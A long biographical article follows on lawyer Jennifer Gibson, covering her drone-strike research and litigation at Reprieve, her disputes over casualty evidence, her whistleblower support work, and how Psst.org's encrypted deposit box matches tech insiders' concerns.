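# Jennifer Gibson: from drone-strike cases at Reprieve to co-founding Psst.org

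## Who is Jennifer Gibson, and how did she come to work on drone strikes?

Jennifer Gibson is an American lawyer who works from Britain and runs Psst.org, a US nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information of public interest. She founded it with Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras in September 2024, was first its legal director, and became executive director in February 2026, according to its announcement, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026). From 2012 to 2022, she investigated drone strikes and other killings by states at Reprieve, a London-based legal charity that acts for victims of extreme human rights abuses. In mid-2022 she moved to The Signals Network as the first legal director of its protection programme (Golden, 2022, *Whistleblower Protection Program New Legal Director*). The Signals Network is a nonprofit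 that supports selected whistleblowers (insiders who disclose suspected wrongdoing or danger) after they have taken information to the press.

Gibson comes from Michigan and earned her first degree, in foreign service, at Alma College, a small liberal arts college in the state. She had expected to become a corporate lawyer. In a 2020 Gates Cambridge profile, *Democracy does not work on a ‘trust me’ basis*, she credits Derick Hulme, a professor at Alma, with changing her life. Hulme ran the college's Model United Nations programme and encouraged her to apply for national scholarships. She won one of them, the Truman Scholarship. In 2001 she went to Cambridge for an MPhil in International Relations, as a member of the first class of Gates Cambridge Scholars.

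Over the next decade, Gibson first worked for Camfed, a charity for girls' education in Africa, where she monitored and evaluated projects. She then moved to Save the Children UK, where she led the design of a multi-million-dollar study of how social transfers, such as cash payments to households, affect children in Africa. Reprieve's staff biography, *Jennifer Gibson*, also lists a job in The Hague with the Special Court for Sierra Leone, where she worked on the trial of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. Neither biography gives years for these jobs, and Reprieve does not specify whether she worked for the prosecution, the defence or the judges in the Taylor case.

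Gibson says her turn to law began with the cash transfers. A payment might get a girl into secondary school, but if she met violence or poor teaching there, the programme could leave her worse off. "We were teaching girls about their rights," she told Gates Cambridge, but the girls lacked the structures they needed to use them. She went to Stanford Law School hoping to change those structures, and graduated in 2012. In her final year she joined the school's human rights clinic, where students do real legal work under faculty supervision. The clinic had just taken on a question about drones.

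### *Living Under Drones*

The United States had been firing missiles from drones into northwest Pakistan since at least June 2004. The drones could stay up for about a day, and pilots steered them from thousands of miles away. The CIA ran the programme covertly as a form of targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a chosen person outside any court process. The US government would neither confirm nor deny the strikes until President Obama acknowledged them in January 2012. Most hit North and South Waziristan, two districts of the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) on the Afghan border. Pakistan's military closed the region to foreigners.

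In December 2011, Reprieve asked the Stanford clinic to investigate independently whether the strikes complied with international law and how much they harmed civilians. Stanford agreed, and a clinic at New York University joined later. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* appeared on 25 September 2012, after nine months of work.

The researchers visited Pakistan twice in 2012, in February and March and again in May, and worked in Islamabad, Rawalpindi, Peshawar and Lahore. They did not enter FATA. They interviewed more than 130 people, including doctors, aid workers, journalists, politicians and officials. Sixty-nine were what the report calls "experiential victims", people from North Waziristan who had survived or witnessed strikes, lived under drone surveillance, or lost relatives. All but one were men, because insecurity and the separation of the sexes kept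 women from travelling. The researchers spoke to each Waziri through a translator for between half an hour and two hours. They compared the accounts with one another and with press reports, and looked at identity cards, medical records and shrapnel.

The report took its death toll from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London-based group of reporters, which counted 2,562 to 3,325 people killed from June 2004 to mid-September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians. The clinics gathered the testimony themselves and reconstructed three strikes in detail, including one on 17 March 2011 that hit a meeting of tribal elders and killed about 40 people. They also described harm to people who had not been hit. Interviewees spoke of constant fear, of children kept home from school, and of neighbours who stayed away from funerals and tribal councils because a gathering might draw fire. Some people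 would not help the wounded because a second missile sometimes followed the first. The report called the evidence that strikes had made Americans safer "ambiguous at best". It also doubted the legality of strikes on people who had no link to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and posed no imminent threat, and called on Washington to publish its legal reasoning and reconsider the policy.

According to the report's acknowledgments, Gibson was one of eight students on the Stanford research team and one of six students who went to Pakistan. She and four other students drafted the initial sections, and she and three others then combined and restructured the drafts. Three teachers, James Cavallaro, Stephan Sonnenberg and Sarah Knuckey, directed the research and had the final edit. Stanford's catalogue accordingly credits the report to Cavallaro, Sonnenberg and Knuckey (2012) alone, while a news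 item from Stanford Law School lists Gibson among the clinic's students. Later biographies, such as re:publica's *Jennifer Gibson*, written for a German conference, describe her as a co-author. That is fair, since she wrote and reworked parts of the text, but she was one of several student authors and did not lead the project.

She soon became one of its public voices. On 4 October 2012 she published an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Living with death by drone*. It argued that commentators were debating how many of the dead were militants and had missed the report's main message, that drones were terrorising an entire population, most of whom would never be hit. She wrote that as many as six drones hovered over a village at once, and that people there had no way to make themselves safe because they could not learn who was on the American list, how someone got on it or how to get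 off it. She compared the use of paid informants with the bounties that had sent innocent men to Guantánamo Bay, and called North Waziristan "the world's largest prison". She also said the strikes were illegal and counterproductive, but gave each point only a sentence.

The article is less precise than the report in places. Gibson wrote that the administration "defines militants as all military-age males". The report attributed this claim to anonymous officials and described a presumption used in counting civilian casualties, which exonerating evidence could overturn. She also wrote that she had interviewed more than 60 people from North Waziristan, which is close to the total for all the teams across both trips.

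The byline, published nine days after the report, also listed her new job as a staff attorney at Reprieve, the campaigning charity that had requested the study. She had got to know Reprieve as a student researcher on the study and took a post there when one came up after law school, though no source gives her starting date. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job shaped her drafting, but the study's best-known critic went on to attack the charity's part in it.

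### The dispute with Christine Fair

Christine Fair, a political scientist at Georgetown University who studies Pakistan, published her critique in Good Authority on 6 October 2014. *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* also covered reports by Amnesty International and Columbia Law School, but Fair called the Stanford and NYU study one of the most problematic.

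Fair's first complaint was a conflict of interest. Reprieve and its Pakistani partner, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, were campaigning to end the strikes, and the report acknowledged their help without explaining their position. She wrote that an anti-drone organisation had "funded and aided" the study. The report's methodology section supports "aided" better than "funded". Reprieve and the foundation organised and paid for most victims' journeys to the interviews, and Stanford paid for translation and rooms. The clinics also stated that they had designed, analysed and written the study independently.

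The choice of interviewees troubled Fair more. The foundation had arranged most of the interviews with victims, and a researcher from the foundation or Reprieve sat in on some. Interviewees in that position may say what they think their hosts want to hear, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Fair also suggested that some might have kept to an anti-drone line because they feared for their journey home or hoped for future trips, but she gave no example. She objected that the researchers had picked out strikes with unusually many civilian deaths, and had blamed drones for fear that was also caused by militants and the Pakistani army. Finally, the reports left out the views of Pakistanis who supported the strikes, some of whom lived in FATA and preferred drones to the army's artillery or Taliban rule.

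Gibson replied on Good Authority the following week. She conceded at once that Reprieve is an advocacy organisation and said it had never hidden this. The rest of her answer was mainly about opinion polls, an Associated Press investigation and the sound of drones.

Gibson accused Fair of relying on a 2010 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, when a 2014 survey showed that only 3% of Pakistanis supported the strikes. The 3% figure is correct. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported 3% approval and 66% disapproval, and The Express Tribune noted that 30% gave no answer. Fair's "sizeable minorities" look small even in the older data. *Little Knowledge of Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (Heimlich, 2010) reported that 35% of Pakistanis had heard of the strikes and that 32% of those thought them necessary, or about 11% of all respondents.

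Gibson's account of the trend is weaker. She wrote that anti-drone feeling had risen significantly between 2010 and 2012. Among people who had heard of the strikes, the share who thought them unnecessary did rise, from 56% to 74%. But Pew also asked about strikes carried out jointly with Pakistan's government, and support for those fell only from 23% to 17%, which Heimlich described as "little changed". The 3% figure from 2014 cannot extend that series, because the 2014 question, as reproduced in Statista's *Do you approve or disapprove of the United States conducting missile strikes* (2014), was about American strikes in several countries and did not mention Pakistani consent. Many people might accept a joint operation but reject a unilateral one.

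None of this addresses Fair's main point about opinion, which concerned the people living under the drones. Pew Research Center (2014) interviewed 1,203 people in a sample that covered about 82% of Pakistan's adults. A national survey of that size would include very few residents of the tribal areas even if interviewers could enter them. Fair granted that Pakistani supporters of the strikes may have exaggerated their numbers in FATA, and left open who there supported drones and why.

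Fair had cited a field investigation by the Associated Press reporter Sebastian Abbot as the right way to do such research. Abbot's article, which the Center for Public Integrity also carried, appeared in early 2012. It described ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous 18 months, using accounts that about 80 villagers gave at the sites. The villagers said at least 194 people had died, of whom 138, about 70%, were militants. Gibson replied that this largely confirmed the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate that 20 to 30% of the dead were civilians.

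Her arithmetic is correct, since the other 56 dead, civilians and tribal police, are 29% of the total. But that share depends heavily on the strike of 17 March 2011, which accounts for 38 of the 56. Without it, the share falls to about 12%. Fair had quoted the figure without that strike, but Gibson omitted that figure. The ten strikes were also among the deadliest, so they are a poor guide to the average strike. The proportion was changing too, and Airwars, drawing on the Bureau's data, put the minimum civilian share at more than 14% in 2011 and 2.5% in 2012.

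Gibson had a stronger case when she said that Abbot's work supported the report on the March strike. American officials maintained that the group was armed and linked to al-Qaeda, but villagers told the Associated Press that it was a meeting to settle a mining dispute, and one of them counted 42 coffins. Their account is independent support for one of the report's central cases. Gibson slightly overstated this evidence, writing of "upwards of 40 tribal elders" when the villagers' count included four Taliban fighters and some tribal police. She also did not mention Fair's conclusion from the study that interviews inside Waziristan were possible.

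Fair argued that Predators and Reapers mostly fly too high to be heard, and that a loud drone would be useless for surveillance. If so, the testimony about constant buzzing, which much of the report's psychological evidence depends on, could not be right. Gibson replied that the question was whether drones did fly low enough to be heard, not whether they needed to. She quoted David Rohde, a *New York Times* reporter whom the Taliban had held for months in the tribal areas. He had described "the buzz of a distant propeller" as a constant reminder of death.

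This is her best point, because Rohde was a trained observer who had spent months on the ground, and his account did not come through Reprieve or its partner. Fair had argued from how the aircraft are meant to work and offered no measurements from Waziristan. But Rohde's evidence does not show how often ordinary villages heard drones, or how much of people's distress came from the militants and the army. Gibson did not address the second question. She also defended Zubair Rehman, a boy quoted by Amnesty, who had described drones flying in pairs, which Fair said they could not do. Gibson, who had accompanied his family to a congressional briefing in 2013, cited a CIA remark about how crowded the sky over Pakistan was. That remark makes it plausible that several drones were overhead at once, but it does not show that they flew in formation.

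Gibson conceded that the strikes selected for the reports might be atypical, but wrote that nobody outside the US government could tell, because the government kept the information secret. That is a reasonable defence of studying the cases one can reach. But it also means that the interviews, while good evidence that certain harms occurred, don't reliably show how common those harms were.

Gibson did not answer the objection about the interviewees. She admitted that Reprieve campaigns against drone strikes, but did not address the fact that its partner arranged most of the interviews with victims, or that the two organisations paid for most of the journeys. She could have pointed out that the report disclosed both facts, along with the number of victims who were the foundation's clients (nine of the 69), and that the researchers checked testimony against other evidence where they could. She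 could also have described how that checking worked, since she had been in Pakistan for it, but she did not mention in her reply that she was one of the report's researchers.

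## What did she do at Reprieve for people harmed by drone strikes?

Gibson joined Reprieve as a staff attorney in 2012. She still had that title in late 2014, but according to her re:publica biography she was by then leading its drone work in Pakistan. By October 2020 she led all its work on drone strikes. In Reprieve's press release that month, *New report exposes secret US drone strikes in Yemen* (2020), she complained that the Trump administration had not "even allocated a desk" to counting the civilians it killed there. E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists her as Head of Assassinations Project, and Reprieve's staff biography lists her as leader of the "extrajudicial executions team". The staff biography mentions investigations in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Kenya, and litigation in the US, the UK and Germany and before the International Criminal Court (ICC), but does not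 describe her part in any single case.

Reprieve investigated strikes, took on survivors or relatives as clients, and then pressed for explanations in courts, parliaments and newspapers. In a statement to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Reprieve (2022) gave the example of Adel al Manthari, the only survivor of a 2018 strike in Yemen that killed four of his relatives. American officials said they had killed militants. When Reprieve's investigators challenged this, the officials told the Daily Beast that they would assess whether the claim of civilian deaths was credible. By February 2022, al Manthari had not heard from any US official.

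### The Rehman family in Washington

On 24 October 2012 a drone fired on a field in North Waziristan where a 67-year-old midwife, Mammana Bibi, was picking okra with her grandchildren. The attack killed her and wounded two of the children, Zubair and Nabila. Press reports described a strike on a car or a house that killed three to five militants. Her son Rafiq ur Rehman, a primary school teacher, said that no road ran past the house, that the missiles had landed in a field and that his mother was the only person killed, according to The Independent's *Pakistani family gives Congress an unprecedented account* (2013).

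Rehman and the two children told their story on Capitol Hill on 29 October 2013. Alan Grayson, a Democratic congressman from Florida, organised the event with Reprieve, and Robert Greenwald, who had filmed the family for a documentary, moderated it. It was an informal briefing, not a committee hearing, according to The Nation's *Drone Victims Appear Before Congress for the First Time*. A single member of Congress cannot summon officials to answer questions, as a committee can. Grayson said he did not expect a formal hearing soon, because Republicans ran the House committees.

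Four other members came, all Democrats: John Conyers, Jan Schakowsky, Rush Holt and Rick Nolan. The Independent wrote that "half a dozen other Democrats" spoke, but The Nation and Common Dreams both name the same five members, including Grayson.

Gibson came as the family's legal representative. Shahzad Akbar, their lawyer in Islamabad, was due to come too, but the US authorities refused him a visa. She told reporters that it was now up to President Obama "to bring this war out of the shadows". Reports from the time show that the visit took place in 2013, although the re:publica biography dates it to 2012. Her biographies also say she testified to Congress. The 2013 briefing is her only appearance there with a known date, and press accounts of it quote testimony from the family but none from her.

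The briefing brought the family's account to a large press audience. Conyers called for a full investigation and compensation. More than eight years later, Reprieve told the Senate committee that Rehman had never received an answer.

### Kareem Khan's tour and her work with parliaments

Reprieve also put this kind of pressure on European governments, because they shared intelligence with the US and let it use bases on their soil. In February 2014 Gibson travelled to Germany, the Netherlands and the UK with Kareem Khan, a Pakistani whose son and brother had died in a strike on his house on 31 December 2009. Akbar, who was also Khan's lawyer, and Noor Behram, a journalist from North Waziristan, went with them.

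The tour almost fell through when men in police uniforms took Khan from his home in Rawalpindi on 5 February. They released him on 14 February, and he said they had beaten and questioned him about his activities. Three days later he was in Germany to meet the Bundestag's foreign affairs and human rights committees, with a meeting at the Foreign Ministry planned for the next day, according to Reprieve's *Drone Victim Meets with German MPs and Officials* (2014). Gibson said that people in Germany, Britain and the US deserved to know about abuses "carried out in their name".

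On 25 February Khan was due to address the All Party Parliamentary Group on Drones in London. Reprieve's *Drone Victim to Address UK MPs for the First Time* (2014) lists Behram and the barrister Jemima Stratford as the other speakers. Stratford had advised members of the group that staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, might face legal consequences if they supplied data for targeting. Khan was also suing the Pakistani police for failing to investigate the deaths, and Reprieve had raised his case in a complaint to the ICC the week before.

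According to re:publica, Gibson worked closely with the all-party group, an informal association of members of parliament that, unlike a select committee, has no official powers. Her biographies also mention evidence to the British and European parliaments but give no dates or committees, so it is unclear whether the British evidence went to a select committee or to this group. She also sat on the University of Birmingham's Policy Commission on the Security Impacts of Drones, which expected to publish its findings in autumn 2014. The commission's chair was Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, which Reprieve was attacking for its role in the strikes.

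### The 2014 count

In November 2014 the charity published a study of men whom the press had reported killed or targeted more than once. Democracy Now!'s *A "Precise" U.S. Drone War?* (2014) introduced Gibson as its author. Reprieve's *You Never Die Twice* (2014) found that as many as 1,147 people may have died in attempts to kill 41 men, 24 of them in Pakistan and 17 in Yemen. Each man "died" about three times on average, and at least seven were probably still alive. Two strikes aimed at Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader, killed 76 children and 29 adults but missed him.

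The researchers began with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's list of strikes from November 2002 to August 2014 and sorted them by the names of the men reported targeted or killed. They then searched for more strikes on the same men and checked the original news stories. They counted a strike if at least one story clearly reported the man was the target or had died. They took most of the death tolls from the Bureau and counted each strike only once in the overall total.

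A single news story is weak evidence, and three-quarters of the reports relied on military or intelligence officials, who were often anonymous. Reprieve acknowledged this and argued that no better information was available. The study also treated a false report of a man's death as a sign that the US had tried to kill him, but an official might have named the wrong man after a strike on someone else. In that case, the strike was not a failed attempt on the named man, though the mistake would still support Gibson's broader point that officials often did not know whom they had killed.

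Much of the coverage said 28 unknown people were killed for every target, which is 1,147 divided by 41. The 1,147 is an upper estimate of everyone else who died, both militants and civilians. It includes deaths in strikes that did kill the intended man, although Reprieve described the 874 deaths in Pakistan as the result of "missed strikes". In Yemen, the study counted other suspected US attacks as well as drone strikes. It also has small errors, such as listing 18 men in Yemen in one place and 17 elsewhere.

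Reprieve later used the number more loosely. *Opaque Transparency* (2016) dropped the words "as many as", and the 2022 statement to the Senate described the failed attempts as "leaving a trail of civilians killed". If the Bureau's figures are right, the dead cannot all have been civilians. In 2016 the Bureau's highest estimate of civilian deaths from all US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia was 1,138, and the strikes on the 41 men accounted for only about a quarter of all deaths in Pakistan and Yemen.

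The individual cases are better evidence. Officials said the strike on Khan's house had killed Haji Omar, a Taliban commander who had already been reported killed in an October 2008 strike. Khan said he had never met Omar, and later reports listed Omar as alive. Reprieve also described a man who shared a name with someone on the American list. Drones targeted him three times and eventually killed him, and the security services then held his brother for almost a year. Reprieve withheld the names and places to protect the family, so outsiders cannot check this account.

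### Faisal bin Ali Jaber's lawsuits

Reprieve's longest court fight was over a strike on 29 August 2012 in Khashamir, a village in eastern Yemen. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, had preached against al-Qaeda there a few days earlier. Three young men came to the village and asked to see him, and he brought his relative Waleed, a policeman, for protection. A drone killed all five. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, an engineer who was Salem's brother-in-law and Waleed's uncle, was in the village for his son's wedding.

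In November 2013, a few weeks after the Rehmans' visit, Reprieve helped Faisal travel to Washington, where he met members of Congress and White House officials. They gave him no explanation. The following year, an official of Yemen's National Security Bureau offered the family a bag containing $100,000 in US bills. He said the money came from the United States but refused to put that in writing.

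Faisal sued in Washington in June 2015. He asked for an apology and a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but no money. Cori Crider, a Reprieve director speaking as his lawyer, offered to drop the case in return for the kind of apology that Obama had given the families of two Western hostages killed by a drone, according to Reprieve's *Obama Moves to Dismiss Case of Yemeni* (2015). The government replied that Faisal had no standing, meaning no legal right to sue on his relatives' behalf, and that the killing was a "political question", a kind of decision that judges leave to the president and Congress.

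The American courts therefore had to decide whether they could review the strike at all. A district court dismissed the case in February 2016, according to ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 30 June 2017. Neither court decided whether the strike was lawful. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent barred the claim, but wrote separately that "our democracy is broken" and that Congress and the president had to establish a way to hold someone accountable.

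In the German case, three Yemenis, Faisal among them, sued the German government in Cologne in October 2014. They argued that the right to life in Germany's constitution obliged the government to stop the US from using Ramstein, an American air base in southwestern Germany, for strikes in Yemen. Drone pilots in the United States send their signals by cable to Ramstein, where a satellite station relays them to the aircraft. Without such a relay, the curvature of the earth would prevent direct control of a drone over Yemen. The most difficult question was whether Germany had any duty to protect foreigners abroad from a third country.

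Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, follows the case through three courts:

- **Cologne, May 2015.** The judges asked only whether the government's view of international law was reasonable. The government had found no sign of violations, and the court accepted this and dismissed the claim.
- **Münster, March 2019.** The appeal court examined the strikes for itself. It found that the US treated its fight with al-Qaeda and associated groups as one potentially worldwide war, and doubted that it attacked only fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. It ordered the government to make sure that the US used Ramstein lawfully and to press Washington if necessary. It did not ban the flights, because drone strikes in Yemen's civil war could in principle be lawful.
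- **Leipzig, November 2020.** The Federal Administrative Court agreed that Germany could owe protection to foreigners abroad, but only if the US was breaking international law regularly. Strong indications were not enough. It also held that the government had done its part by consulting Washington and obtaining assurances, and it reversed the Münster ruling.

Talmon, a professor of international law at Bonn, concluded that the last test made such claims practically impossible to win, because the Americans held the evidence and were unlikely to share it.

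Two of the plaintiffs, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, took the case to the Constitutional Court in 2021. It ruled against them on 15 July 2025. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain that the court began with a general mandate to protect basic human rights, even abroad. This mandate becomes a specific duty towards particular people only if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger that the other country will systematically break the rules that protect life. Weighty indications of that danger are enough, whereas the 2020 test required plaintiffs to prove a pattern of past violations. But judges must give considerable weight to the German government's reading of international law if it is defensible.

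The family lost because the court could not establish that the US used indefensible criteria to tell fighters from civilians (Jones, 2025, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*). The relatives called the ruling "dangerous and disturbing". Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a Berlin legal charity that supported the case with Reprieve, said that it "leaves the door open for future cases" (ECCHR, 2025, *No responsibility, no consequences*). Both reactions are fair, because future plaintiffs have a principle to rely on but will find the government's view hard to overcome.

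Schüller and Sönke Hilbrans represented the family at that stage, according to a photo caption in BTA's *Germany US Drones* (2025). Gibson had left Reprieve three years earlier. Her part in the German case is less clear. In December 2014 she told Democracy Now! from Berlin that "we've brought litigation" there, and she later wrote about the case at length, but no account of it shows her drafting the claim or arguing in court.

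### *Death by Data*

Gibson made her fullest legal argument from these years in *Death by Data*, an article in E-International Relations dated 18 February 2021 and taken from a book on remote warfare. The article is about metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who called whom, when and from where, rather than its content. It opens with the Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a US programme to bring AI into military operations, and then turns to Faisal's case.

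In the process she describes, American and allied agencies first collect phone and internet records through mass surveillance in countries such as Yemen, where the US has few human sources. Software then searches the records for behaviour that resembles a known militant's. Her example is SKYNET, a National Security Agency programme revealed in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It looked for unusual travel, frequent changes of handset and phones that were often switched off. Once someone is a target, the military may find him through his SIM card. She quotes a drone operator as saying "we're targeting a cell phone" in the hope that the right person is holding it.

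SKYNET can mistake journalists and preachers for militants because their records can look similar. It gave its highest score to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Pakistan, who met militants to interview them. Gibson also cites the statistician Patrick Ball, who pointed out that the agency had very few known terrorists with which to train and test the program. If it used the same people for both, the results would look far too good. Even a tiny error rate would wrongly flag about 15,000 Pakistanis. Gibson gives the rate as 0.008, but the figure of 15,000 is correct only if she means 0.008%.

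She then applies the law of armed conflict. She assumes it governs the strikes because human rights law would be even stricter. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, do everything feasible to verify a target, and treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. Metadata can show that two people met, but not why, so it can't show whether Salem met the three men to plan an attack or to tell them that al-Qaeda was wrong.

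She concludes that an adequate, independent investigation after each strike is the "bare minimum" of feasible precautions. An algorithm improves only if someone finds and corrects its mistakes. Without an investigation, the US cannot know whether it hit a lawful target, so it will repeat the same errors.

This is a good practical argument, but its legal step is less secure. The duty to verify applies before an attack, so an investigation afterwards can only count as a precaution for the next one. The rule about doubt is also contested. Talmon records that in 2020 the Federal Administrative Court found no evidence that it was part of customary law in conflicts between a state and an armed group. Gibson relies heavily on the 2019 Münster ruling, which she places in "March of this year", so she evidently wrote the text in 2019. By the time it appeared online in 2021, the higher court had overturned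 that ruling, and the article does not mention this.

Her examples also don't show that an algorithm led to a wrongful killing. She acknowledges that nobody outside the government knows whether the US used SKYNET for strikes. She calls the attack on Salem and Waleed a probable "signature" strike, based on suspicious behaviour instead of a known identity. But the three visitors may have been the targets, and nothing shows how the US chose them. The best support for her general claim comes from Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said in 2014 that the US kills people "based on metadata".

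Reprieve tried to test the issue in court for Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria who survived five strikes in the summer of 2016. He believed that the US had mistaken him for a member of rebel groups because he interviewed their leaders, and he sued in 2017 to learn whether he was on a kill list. A judge let the case proceed in 2018, but the government then invoked state secrets. An appeals court ruled in January 2021 that he lacked standing, because it saw no plausible basis for concluding that the US was trying to kill him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

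## Why did she turn to tech whistleblowers, and how does Psst.org work?

Gibson's drone work had depended on insiders. The US government told her clients almost nothing, and *Death by Data* drew heavily on leaked documents. When The Signals Network announced on 22 June 2022 that she would start work there the following week, she called whistleblowers a "crucial part" of her work over the past decade. Golden quotes her as saying that whistleblowers had held private reconciliation meetings with her clients.

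In January 2025 she gave TIME a harsher account. She said she had spent ten years watching national security whistleblowers "risk everything" to disclose things the public had a right to know, and "we as civil society failed to really protect" them. Campaigners used the disclosures to seek accountability for abuses, she said, while many of the whistleblowers went to jail with little press attention. She named no cases. She was launching Psst at the time, so hindsight may have made her account harsher, but it is consistent with her statement from 2022.

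Neither statement explains why she chose technology. She was already interested in it, since *Death by Data* had touched on protests by Google employees. But The Signals Network helped people from many fields, and she may have turned to tech because many of its clients worked there. In 2023, her first full year, it supported 45 whistleblowers, almost half of them from tech, according to its *Reflecting on our impact in 2023*.

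### MacGann, Motaung and Navaroli

The Uber Files came out in July 2022, within weeks of her arrival. Mark MacGann, who ran Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016, gave The Guardian more than 124,000 internal records. They showed that Uber had broken local laws to enter markets and lobbied politicians for favours. MacGann named himself as the source a few days after publication. Gibson wrote The Signals Network's *Uber Files Whistleblower to Give Evidence to European Parliament* (2022), which announced that he would testify on 25 October and that the network was giving him legal and advocacy support.

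Two weeks before the hearing, MacGann threatened to pull out because the committee had put him on a panel with Uber's head of EU public policy. The Signals Network wrote to the member of parliament in charge that the shared panel exposed him to further legal risk and "additional, unnecessary, trauma". The member's office moved the two to separate panels, according to *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament* by ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that coordinated the Uber Files. ICIJ does not name the letter's author. The network later provided MacGann with legal counsel when he testified to the French, Dutch and Belgian parliaments.

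Daniel Motaung's case began before Gibson joined The Signals Network. He had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya for Sama, a contractor that paid about $2 an hour, and developed post-traumatic stress disorder from watching beheadings and other violence. He lost the job in 2019 after trying to organise more than 100 colleagues. According to the network's *Impact*, its legal support allowed him to tell his story safely to TIME, which published it in February 2022. After Gibson arrived, the network continued to give him psychological and career support. Its partner Foxglove, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in tech, represents him in a lawsuit that accuses Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, of human trafficking and union busting.

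Gibson's work as a lawyer is better documented in the case of Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter policy official who had warned her managers about violent posts before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation that also worked on the case, describes the Signals Network's legal director, a post Gibson held, as Navaroli's co-counsel for a House committee hearing in February 2023.

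Navaroli received death and rape threats after going public, and said in The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black* (2024) that she now earned a fraction of her old salary. In the same article, Gibson advised would-be whistleblowers to work out what they wanted to say and achieve, and to find a support network "before you do anything". Such preparation can reduce the risk of speaking up, though one person still bears it. Gibson also observed that women were less likely to speak up, perhaps because they were less able to take the risk.

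### Three insiders and a story that never came out

Gibson kept meeting people who had important information "but not enough to risk everything", as she put it in the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. She thinks tech companies learned the wrong lesson from Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents. They restricted access to information and watched their staff more closely rather than behaving better, and each insider now sees less as a result.

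Her main example comes from the war in Gaza. Three whistleblowers at Meta had information about how the company was moderating posts, she said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025). Each had "a piece of the puzzle", but two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and the story never came out.

Gibson is the only source for this episode. She did not name the journalists or describe what each insider knew, so outsiders cannot judge whether their combined information would have made a publishable story. The three insiders had already come forward, so they were not stopped by the first-mover problem, in which several insiders share a concern but none speaks because the first to do so bears most of the risk. According to GIJN, MacGann waited many months for worried colleagues at Uber to act before he did.

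Gibson proposes to address both problems with a central place where people can leave what they know before they decide whether to act. She had noticed that whistleblowers who came forward in groups tended to fare better, because their employer could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information and they had one another to talk to. This is her impression from her own cases, and she gives no figures.

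### The founding of Psst

Gibson founded Psst in September 2024 with two co-founders who had also worked with whistleblowers. Amber Scorah had left the Jehovah's Witnesses and spoken out against their restrictions. She later led Lioness, an organisation that helped whistleblowers tell their stories. Rebecca Petras, a former journalist, had headed operations at The Signals Network. MacGann joined the founding board, according to Psst's *About US*.

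Psst's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, lists $400,000 from the "Silicon Valley Community Fund" and $16,000 from individuals. The founders declined to name the individuals to Columbia Journalism Review. By August 2025, Petras was saying the money came from "a private tech foundation and individual donors", according to Rachyl Jones's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (2025). It is unclear whether the foundation is the Fund.

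Psst opened the Safe, its encrypted online deposit box for people in government as well as tech, on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Psst calls itself nonpartisan, but it chose the date deliberately. Gibson told Columbia Journalism Review that the guardrails in both fields were "very shaky, if not coming off", and that in the past insiders had put them back.

### How the Safe works

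Psst sets out the process on the Safe's entry screen, and TIME's account fills in some of the details:

1. Psst asks whether the visitor is using a work computer, phone or network. If so, the employer may already have logged the visit. The visitor should leave, clear the browser's cache and come back on a personal device with no work software on it.
2. The visitor describes the concern and chooses either to speak to a lawyer now or to wait until someone else deposits a related concern.
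3. The visitor can tag the deposit with the employer, the department and the type of concern, using drop-down boxes.
4. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. The text of a waiting deposit stays encrypted.
5. If the tags match, a lawyer decrypts the deposits to check that they are really related.
6. The lawyer contacts each depositor separately to discuss the legal options. Psst connects them only if both consent.

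Anyone who asks for contact, now or after a match, must confirm that they are seeking legal advice. Psst relies on this confirmation to claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from forced disclosure. Visitors also consent to the matching process when they enter, so a lawyer may read a waiting deposit without asking its author again. Their later consent affects only whether depositors learn about each other.

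Suppose Ana, a test engineer at an AI company, knows that its chatbot for hospitals failed a safety test. Ben, a salesman she has never met, knows that the company told hospitals the chatbot had passed. In March, Ana deposits what she knows, tags it "product safety" and chooses to wait. In June, Ben deposits what he knows under the same company and tag. A lawyer notices the match, decrypts both deposits and sees that the company may have misled its customers. She contacts Ana and Ben separately. If Ben says no, Ana does not find out who he is, although she knows from the lawyer's call that somebody shares her concern. If both agree, they can talk to each other and decide with the lawyer whether to approach a journalist, a regulator or a court.

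The lawyers do not read waiting deposits, so they could easily have missed the connection if Ben had tagged his "fraud". Tags work best when two people have seen the same thing, and are less reliable when insiders in different departments hold different parts of a story, which is the situation Gibson most wants to fix.

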